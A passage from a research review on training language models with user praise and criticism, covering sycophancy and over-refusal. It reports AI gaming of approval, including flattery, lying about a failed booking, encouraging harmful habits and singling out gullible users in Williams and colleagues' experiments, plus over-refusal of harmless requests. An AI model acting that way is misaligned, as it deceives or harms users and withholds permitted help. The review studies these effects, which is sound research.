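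Evaluators preferred summaries from the model finetuned on the revisions to ones written by people 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the model finetuned on the original summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so this is modest evidence of improvement. However, the comments clearly affected the revisions. When the model saw a comment, 72 percent of the chosen revisions included at least one of its points, compared with 15 percent of revisions written without seeing it.

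The method depends on a model that can act on criticism. In a simpler test, models had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, and the smaller versions succeeded at most 8.7 percent of the time.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model on criticised answers without correcting them or making the model less likely to produce them. They put the comment before the question and trained the model to reproduce the answer that had received it, so a bad answer became an example of what to write after a bad review. When using the model, they put a favourable review before each new question.

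They call the result a feedback-conditional policy. In the ideal case, the probability of answer y after comment c is

π(y | c) ∝ π_ref(y) · P(c | y)

where P(c | y) is the probability that the answer would receive that comment. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, and a reviewer would praise A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent. After a favourable comment, the products are 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, so B's probability rises to 69 percent. After an unfavourable comment, A's probability is 97 percent.

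Every update makes an answer more likely after its own comment, so this training doesn't have the runaway effect of penalties. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed set of answers with comments by GPT-5-nano. The model then wrote new answers after favourable comments, GPT-5-nano reviewed them, and training continued with the new reviews. If one of these new answers got a bad review, the model learned to associate the answer with that review.

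| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Finetuning on correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments on a fixed set of answers | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Finetuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments on fixed answers, then on new ones | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Learning from both good and bad answers worked slightly worse on the fixed set than imitating only the correct ones. With new answers, the method matched the best GRPO result on each group of tests. GRPO used numerical scores from the same reviewer, so a single score was about as useful for accuracy as the full comment.

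The model learned to distinguish good work from bad. On MATH-500, it solved 68.5 percent of problems after a favourable comment and 17.1 percent after a very unfavourable one, compared with 63.8 percent before training. It also responded to details in the comments. After a comment that mentioned unnecessary code, 74 percent of its answers contained code, compared with 23 percent after the favourable comment. A drawback is that the model can still write bad answers, and will do so if the prompt contains a bad review.

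Under otherwise identical settings, better comments raised average accuracy on the mathematics tests somewhat, from 32.8 percent with vaguer comments in the style of an ordinary user to 35.3 percent with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. When the model was praised for brevity, it wrote shorter answers, received more such praise, and then wrote even shorter ones. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

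## Do people praise and criticise evenly when they rate answers?

People do not praise and criticise evenly, and which they do more often depends on the setting. People who train a learning program with rewards and punishments often give more rewards, while users who type replies to a chatbot complain far more often than they praise. How often people criticise is separate from how heavily a fault weighs in their judgement. Psychologists have good evidence that bad events tend to weigh more than good ones of similar size, which they call negativity bias, but most of that evidence comes from situations unlike rating a model's answers.

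### Frequency and weight

Counting ratings shows how often people praise answers, but not how they weigh merits against faults. Suppose a rater gives eight thumbs-ups and two thumbs-downs. The rater may forgive small faults, or may reject every answer with a fault and have seen eight faultless ones. To tell how heavily raters weigh each, a researcher has to compare a merit with a fault of equal size and see which changes the rating more.

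Comparisons between two answers don't show how often raters would praise or criticise. Each comparison produces one preferred and one rejected answer, so praise and criticism come out even whether the rater liked both answers or neither. Negativity bias could still lead raters to prefer an answer with fewer faults over one with more merits.

### Evidence that bad outweighs good

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed research on emotions, relationships, first impressions, learning and other subjects. They concluded that bad events, including criticism, affect people more than an equal amount of good events of the same type, but accepted that many good events can outweigh one bad one.

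It is hard to compare good and bad events of equal size. In a 1978 study, lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year after winning, while people paralysed in accidents remained less happy. But paralysis may be a bigger change than winning a lottery. Animal experiments have a similar problem, since nobody knows how many food pellets equal one electric shock.

A 1973 experiment by Costantini and Hoving came closer to a fair test. Some children started with an empty container and won marbles for doing well, while others started with a full one and lost marbles for doing badly. Both groups had the same number of marbles at stake. The children had to walk as slowly as possible along a board, or wait as long as possible before reporting a match, and those who could lose marbles held back longer. But both tasks call for restraint, and the threat of a loss may work better for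 teaching restraint than for other kinds of learning.

Punishment also worked better than reward in several experiments that required an active response. In one, people learned faster from hearing "Wrong" after mistakes than from hearing "Correct" after successes. If the experimenter never misses a mistake or a success, silence means "right" to the first group and "wrong" to the second, so both groups have the same information and the difference must come from how they react to it. In another experiment, with 540 schoolchildren, a loud noise after errors worked better than a token after correct choices. The noise alone also worked better than the noise and the token together, which is odd if the noise was simply the stronger signal.

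Baumeister and colleagues had a weak method for finding evidence. They could not search systematically for words as common as "good" and "bad", so they began with about 100 replies to a request on a mailing list for psychologists. This may have favoured memorable examples of the effect, although they also looked for exceptions. In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the review's authors said that no genuine exception had turned up since, all else being equal.

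The good and bad parts of a model's answer often differ in importance. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that deletes inactive accounts. Without its final condition, the command deletes every account. A rater who rejects the whole answer because that condition is missing has judged the consequences correctly and need not have a negativity bias.

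### Why teachers often reward more than they punish

People who train a learning program often give more rewards than punishments. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards. Most people gave more positive rewards than negative ones, even early in training, when the robot was making many mistakes.

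One possible reason is that teachers use rewards to communicate. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe an owner teaching a dog to walk along a path to the house. The owner gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction, to mean "yes, that way". Suppose the house is three steps away and the dog loses no biscuits for stepping back. A dog that understands the message goes home and gets three biscuits, but one that only wants biscuits can earn ten in 20 steps by walking back and forth without ever going in.

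In three sets of experiments, some with virtual dogs, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly inclined to use feedback to communicate, even though this created loops that a reward-seeking learner could exploit. For example, a dog given a biscuit for each step towards a destination could step back and then forward again to get another. An owner who saw biscuits as an incentive would prevent this by penalising backward steps or rewarding the dog only when it arrived.

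Reinforcement learning treats approval as something to maximise, even when people meant it as a message. A model can't collect repeated praise when it gives one answer and receives one verdict. But a model trained to maximise approval over a whole conversation might solve a problem in many small steps and be thanked for each. This is a conjecture, because the experiments did not involve language models.

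Teachers may also stop praising a skill once the learner has mastered it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a training method that assumes people give less positive feedback for a correct action as the learner improves. GRPO's advantages for correct answers also shrink as the model improves. If users praise a model less as it improves, a drop in praise doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse.

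### What users write to chatbots

Users often give feedback in their replies without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for this feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them.

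| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Said the model was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Said the model was wrong, without a fix | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Only 31 messages told the model that it was wrong, or about 3.4 for every case of praise. Counting everything except praise as criticism raises the ratio to about ten to one, but someone who rephrases a request may be correcting their own unclear question, and someone who asks for more detail may have liked the answer so far.

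The researchers then used a language model to search the rest of the collection. It extracted 173,859 examples of feedback, about 15 negative for each positive. On the hand-labelled conversations, only 43 percent of what it extracted matched the human labels, so these counts are rough. The model didn't confuse praise with complaints, but it sometimes labelled an ordinary follow-up question as a complaint, which would inflate the ratio.

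In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in a smaller set of conversations. In 34 random conversations from WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Praise was rare there too. These late messages may not be typical, because a few long conversations can supply many of them and users who already have what they want tend to leave.

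Professional programmers show a similar imbalance. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of messages from 372 Google developers to an internal coding assistant. A language model classified about 7 percent of the messages as negative in tone, 1 percent as positive and 75 percent as neutral. The rest opened a conversation, so there was no answer yet to react to. The classification agreed with human reviewers in 75 percent of a sample. Because neutral messages were so common, small errors in classifying them could change the ratio of negative to positive messages substantially. If the classifier missed praise in 4 percent of them, the true ratio would be 7 to 4 instead of 7 to 1.

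As a share of all feedback, praise is rare in each of these sets of messages.

| Feedback | Share that is positive |
|---|---|
| Chat messages labelled by hand (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 9% |
| Chat messages labelled by a model (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | about 6% |
| Tone of developers' messages (Nam and colleagues) | about 13% |

Part of the imbalance probably arises because criticism is more useful to the user than praise. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, typing a correction can bring a better answer within seconds, while thanks brings nothing. Conversations with a negative tone are also longer, averaging about ten turns at Google, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. These figures can't show how much each cause contributes.

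Clicked ratings may be less negative than typed feedback, because a dissatisfied user can type a complaint to try to get a better answer, while a thumbs-down doesn't fix the answer. Product ratings on shopping sites tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

The ratio of praise to criticism affects how much weight a developer should give each in training. With about ten complaints for every case of praise, KTO's recommended weights would make each case of praise count at least ten times as much as a complaint. If three quarters of the feedback were praise instead, each complaint would count two to three times as much as a case of praise.

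### Silence and self-selection

Most answers receive no rating. The Google developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work. *Feedback by Design* (2026) examines four barriers to giving chatbots feedback and tests an interface meant to lower them.

If satisfied and dissatisfied users aren't equally willing to rate, the ratings misstate how satisfied users are. Let g be the share of answers that satisfy the user, and suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The share of thumbs-ups is then

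g / (g + k(1 − g))

Suppose 75 percent of the ratings are thumbs-ups. That share is compatible with very different levels of satisfaction.

| Dissatisfied users' willingness to rate, compared with satisfied users' | Answers that satisfied the user |
|---|---|
| One third | 50% |
| Equal | 75% |
| Three times | 90% |
| Ten times | 97% |

Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't show which row is right. A developer could instead ask people to rate a random sample of answers and try to get a response from nearly everyone asked.

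Treating silence as approval would be risky too. A silent user may be satisfied, busy, unaware of a mistake, or no longer using the assistant. Developers whose messages had a more negative tone in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of only 0.15). If dissatisfaction drives people away, later feedback will come increasingly from those satisfied enough to stay. The Google sample also excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, which probably removed some people who disliked the assistant immediately.

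### How useful the praise and complaints are

Praise in chats doesn't always mean the answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than random requests. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, however, the praised answers also tended to follow clearer and more demanding requests than average, so praise there was probably a better sign of a good answer.

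Complaints can be specific to one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, and the original recipe may have been good. In a 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9 percent should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its decisions. A developer who penalised every answer that drew a complaint would therefore often penalise answers that suited other people.

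Training results reflect this noise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on praised answers, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original pretrained model 78 percent of the time. A model finetuned on randomly chosen chats was preferred 75 percent of the time, so selecting for praise added little. Adding criticism with KTO raised the figure to 79 percent. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from KTO on similar feedback. With feedback from the LMSYS conversations, KTO left Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on WildBench, a set of harder user requests, from 26.0 to 21.3. With feedback from WildChat, it improved Mistral-7B's scores on both.

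The content of a complaint may be more useful than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either with the user's complaint or from scratch. A reward model given the complaint scored the answers written with it higher only 48 percent of the time, and one given just the original request scored them higher 19 percent of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in reply that automatic judges miss real improvements. They selected real conversations in which a revision fixed the problem only when the model had seen the complaint. An AI judge comparing that revision with the unsuccessful one chose correctly in 34 percent of cases for a large model and 54 percent for a small one. The test's weakness is that a second AI judge decided which revisions fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed poorly with people's on the real conversations. They agreed well on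 answers with errors the researchers had planted. On those answers, the first judge chose correctly in 55 percent of cases for the large model and 81 percent for the small one, so it still missed many genuine corrections.

### Do raters agree more about errors?

Raters agree more when they look for specific errors than when they choose the better of two answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), raters checked long answers against source passages and marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. The same raters also compared pairs of answers.

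Two people marked the errors in each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. People agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the more concrete definitions. Marking errors and choosing the better answer each took about six minutes per question. Training on the marked errors reduced every type of error more than training on the preferences did.

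Raters can agree on every fault in two answers and still differ on which they prefer overall. If one answer contains a false sentence and the other omits an important fact, two people may notice both problems but disagree about which is worse.

These results favour specific feedback, but not necessarily negative feedback. The raters never marked specific merits, such as a clear explanation or a well-chosen example, so they might have agreed on those just as well. Chance agreement also complicates such comparisons when errors are rare. Two people who each flag a random 10 percent of sentences will agree on about 82 percent of them, mostly by leaving the same sentences unmarked.

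### How to measure negativity bias in ratings

None of these studies of model answers measures negativity bias directly, because none compares a fault with an equally important merit. A researcher could do this by making two versions of one answer, one with an added fault and one with an added merit. One group of readers would say how much each change was worth to them, for example in money or time saved. A second group would rate the answers. If the fault lowered the ratings by 2 points and a merit of equal worth raised them by 1, the fault would have twice the weight.

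The original answer would need a rating near the middle of the scale. An answer that scores 4 out of 5 can gain only one point but lose three, so even a balanced rater would seem to have a negativity bias. The researcher could use the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted as the faults, but would still need to create matching merits.

### Why criticism seems to work better than it does

People can overestimate what criticism achieves even when they criticise no more than they praise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this while teaching flight instructors in the Israeli air force. He had told them that rewarding good performance works better than punishing mistakes, but one instructor objected that cadets usually flew worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre and better after a scolding for a poor one.

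The instructor's observation was probably accurate, but it didn't show that praise harmed the cadets or that scolding helped. Performance depends partly on luck. An unusually good performance probably involved good luck, which is unlikely to recur in full, so the next one tends to be closer to average. Likewise, an unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one. This is called regression to the mean.

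Suppose a cadet's skill never changes and each flight scores 50, 60 or 70 with equal probability. The instructor praises every 70 and criticises every 50.

| Score | Response | Average next score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Praise | 60 | −10 |
| 60 | None | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | Criticism | 60 | +10 |

Performance falls after praise and rises after criticism here, even though the feedback has no effect. If praise really added 3 points to the next flight's score and criticism took away 3, the average score would be 63 after praise and 57 after criticism. The instructor would still see a fall of 7 points after praise and a rise of 7 after criticism, so criticism would wrongly seem to be the better method.

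Experiments avoid this mistake by comparing groups that start out alike. In the marble experiment, lucky and unlucky performances should have been about equally common in both groups, so regression to the mean can't explain why the children who could lose marbles did better. Punishment can therefore work well in some tasks even if people overestimate how well it works in everyday life.

Chatbot users can make the instructor's mistake. If a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time, a user who complains about a wrong answer and tries again has a 70 percent chance of getting a correct one, even if the model ignores the complaint. To measure the complaint's effect, a researcher needs to compare retries with and without it.

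Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 2,000 answers with planted errors to test how much a comment about the error helps a model fix it. A large model fixed the error 86.3 percent of the time when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6 percent of the time when also given the comment. The comment helped a small model more, raising its success rate from 42.7 to 77.9 percent.

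## What does training on approval do to a model's character?

Training on approval makes a model more agreeable if agreeable answers win more approval than honest ones. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In simulations, training on approval has also taught models to lie to users and encourage their addictions. Models are often sycophantic before they are trained on anyone's preferences, so approval is not the only cause of sycophancy. A thumbs-down on a correct but unwelcome answer teaches much the same lesson as a thumbs-up on a flattering one, so there is little reason to blame praise in particular.

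### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

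OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the later account, OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

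For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward has 10 percent of the total weight, the honest answer scores 1.5 points higher overall. If that weight rises above 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, even though neither reward has changed.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave some users the new version in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the users' response. Thumbs ratings are a poor check on a model trained to earn them. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour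 block a release even when A/B results look good.

The incident can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because several things had changed at once and neither account compares the update with a version that lacked the new reward. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta tested one such reward more carefully in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive one. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

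| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1 percent of answers receive a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 19 percent.

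The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers did not get longer. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

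The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this. The problem arose partly because the data treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most of those answers were probably fine.

### Simulated users who reward harm

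In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users approve of harmful answers. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so other language models played the users and rated each conversation as those users would. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations.

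| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky activity | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
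| Politics | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most of the users unwilling to reward harmful advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it, the model learned to give it to them and behaved well with the rest. It identified them from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When half of the users were susceptible and differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, the model learned to identify them by their favourite colour.

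Two kinds of mitigation had limited success:

- **Adding safety data.** Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make it look safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

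These results show what a model can learn from bad feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky activities led to good experiences by design. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2 percent result makes realism less important, because a model may learn from bad feedback even if only a small minority of users are susceptible.

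### Do people prefer flattery to the truth?

Sometimes they do, but the preference is weaker than these cases might suggest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic. They praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

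The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

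In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts containing 266 common misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score possible replies. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a simple correction 95 percent of the time. The comparison was lopsided because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction included no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45 percent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were judging replies to someone else and couldn't look up the facts, so they may have erred because they were persuaded rather than because they enjoy flattery.

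Agreement is also often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both how strongly an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus how often the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
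|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF and Community Alignment datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right. But users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models, strongly preferred agreement even with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot are more like Chatbot Arena votes than paid annotation, so they may be more biased towards agreement. Even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to agree too readily, if the model learns that agreement earns approval but not that the user should be right.

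### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training against a reward model makes sycophancy worse. When a prompt states a false belief, the possible answers can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal RLHF training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the KL weight, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

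Let p be the starting probability of agreement. Let m_A be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m_C the average over its correcting answers. After training, the probability of agreement is

p · m_A / (p · m_A + (1 − p) · m_C)

This is greater than p exactly when m_A is greater than m_C. If β is large, training changes the model only a little and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Agreement then increases if the starting model's agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than its correcting ones.

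Suppose the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time.

| Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Agreement after light training (β = 10) | Agreement after heavy training (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 28% | 14% |
| 1 | 2 | 32% | 54% |
| 1 | 4 for one answer in ten, 0 for the rest | 29% | 50% |

In the last row, the average reward for agreeing answers is only 0.4, so light training slightly reduces agreement. Heavy training increases it because the model concentrates on the few agreeing answers with very high rewards. A developer who checks only average rewards, or tests the model only early in training, could miss the increase.

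The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1 percent of the time, the rewards in the second row would raise agreement to less than 3 percent, even with heavy training.

The difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters. If the reward model fits their preferences exactly, the sign of this difference depends on the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Counting their choices can give the wrong sign. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time when compared with nine in ten corrections, but only 1 percent of the time when compared with the tenth, which is exceptionally good. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so light training would make the model agree less often.

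Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions with a false belief added to the prompt. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When they sampled several ordinary answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. This suggests that the theorem's main prediction holds beyond the ideal training it assumes.

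Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(m_A/m_C), or zero if this is negative

In the table, heavy training would need a penalty of 1 in the second row and 0.85 in the third to return agreement to 30 percent. The penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that don't increase agreement, so the model should lose as little as possible of what it gained from training. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model started with.

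Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction. It requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when an answer only implies agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the program's mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single average penalty. They report that earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers.

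### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can amplify sycophancy, but much of it is present before preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The figures below are the ranges across the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | After pretraining | After supervised finetuning | After preference training |
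|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% |
| Echoing the user's opinions | 72% or just under | 80–92% | 82–92% |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is consistent with the theorem, under which training can either increase or decrease sycophancy. The results don't rule out that training on thumbs ratings increases sycophancy, because these models learned from pairs of answers rather than live users' reactions.

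Some of the disagreement about RLHF may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can change its answer because the user's claim strongly affected it or because it was never confident in its original answer. Later training mostly changes the model's confidence.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

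### Is praise to blame?

Cheng attributes sycophancy to training on positive preferences and expects training on prohibitions to avoid it. But training on criticism can also make a model sycophantic. Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and gives a thumbs-down when the model corrects them. Training on that rating makes the correction less likely and can make agreement more likely, even though no response was praised.

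If users approved of every answer that agreed with them and disapproved of every other answer, training only on the thumbs-ups would have the same average effect as training only on the thumbs-downs, as with correct and incorrect answers in mathematics. The theorem's result also doesn't depend on whether the rewards are praise or criticism. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the second row of the worked example would make them −2 and −1, and agreement would still rise to 54 percent.

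Three experiments bear on the question, though none was designed to answer it:

- Williams and colleagues first trained their models by imitating only the most highly rated conversations. The results were similar to those from training on both thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but the models learned more slowly and less reliably. Adding criticism therefore didn't prevent the harm, and may have sped it up.
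- Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed what it rewarded. They used GRPO, which balances praise and criticism, with an AI judge that either emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy or played them down. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions.
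- In the tests by Yang and colleagues, supervised finetuning, which uses only praise, made all three models more likely to echo opinions and validate users, but less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure. Praise alone therefore doesn't determine the direction, although the pretrained models needed different prompts, which makes that comparison less exact.

Together, these findings suggest that the standard for approval affects a model's character more than whether the signal is positive or negative. They don't cover a model trained only on users' disapproval.

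A direct test would need answers independently labeled for whether the user liked them and whether they were correct. Half the prompts would contain a true belief and half a false one, so that agreeing would not always be wrong. Researchers would then train four copies of the same model and measure how often each agreed with false beliefs in new prompts.

| Training | Agreement with false beliefs if the standard is to blame | Agreement with false beliefs if praise is to blame |
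|---|---|---|
| Praise for answers users liked | Rises | Rises |
| Criticism of answers users disliked | Rises | Doesn't rise |
| Praise for correct answers | Falls | Rises |
| Criticism of incorrect answers | Falls | Doesn't rise |

The researchers should compare the four models after each has moved equally far from the starting model, since penalties can otherwise keep pushing a model further away. They would also have to count evasive answers separately, because a model trained on criticism might stop agreeing with false beliefs by avoiding the subject.

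Cheng's argument also depends on what raters are asked. A rater who has to name a specific error may notice a falsehood that they would overlook when choosing the better answer. To test this, researchers could put both questions to different raters about the same answers, convert each set of judgements into the same mixture of praise and criticism, and train a model on each. If the models still differed in sycophancy, the cause would be the question raters were asked, not whether the training signal was praise or criticism.

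## What does training on disapproval do to a model's character?

Training on disapproval could make a model needlessly cautious, more likely to write as if distressed when users criticise it, or better at hiding its faults. Of these, only concealment has appeared in experiments that applied penalties and measured the result. Many models refuse harmless requests, and some produce despairing text after repeated rejection, but the experiments below don't show that criticism during training causes either habit. In one experiment, training that included criticism made a model much calmer.

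### Does criticism make a model too cautious?

Heavy penalties for mistakes can make refusing a better choice than answering. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a mistake scores −c, and a refusal scores 0. Answering then scores higher than refusing, on average, only if the chance of being correct is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50 percent if c is 1 and 75 percent if c is 3.

The same caution can arise without any criticism. With c = 3, adding 3 to every reward gives 4 for a correct answer, 3 for a refusal and 0 for a mistake. No reward is negative now, but the threshold is still 75 percent. Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) can therefore come from approving of refusals too readily.

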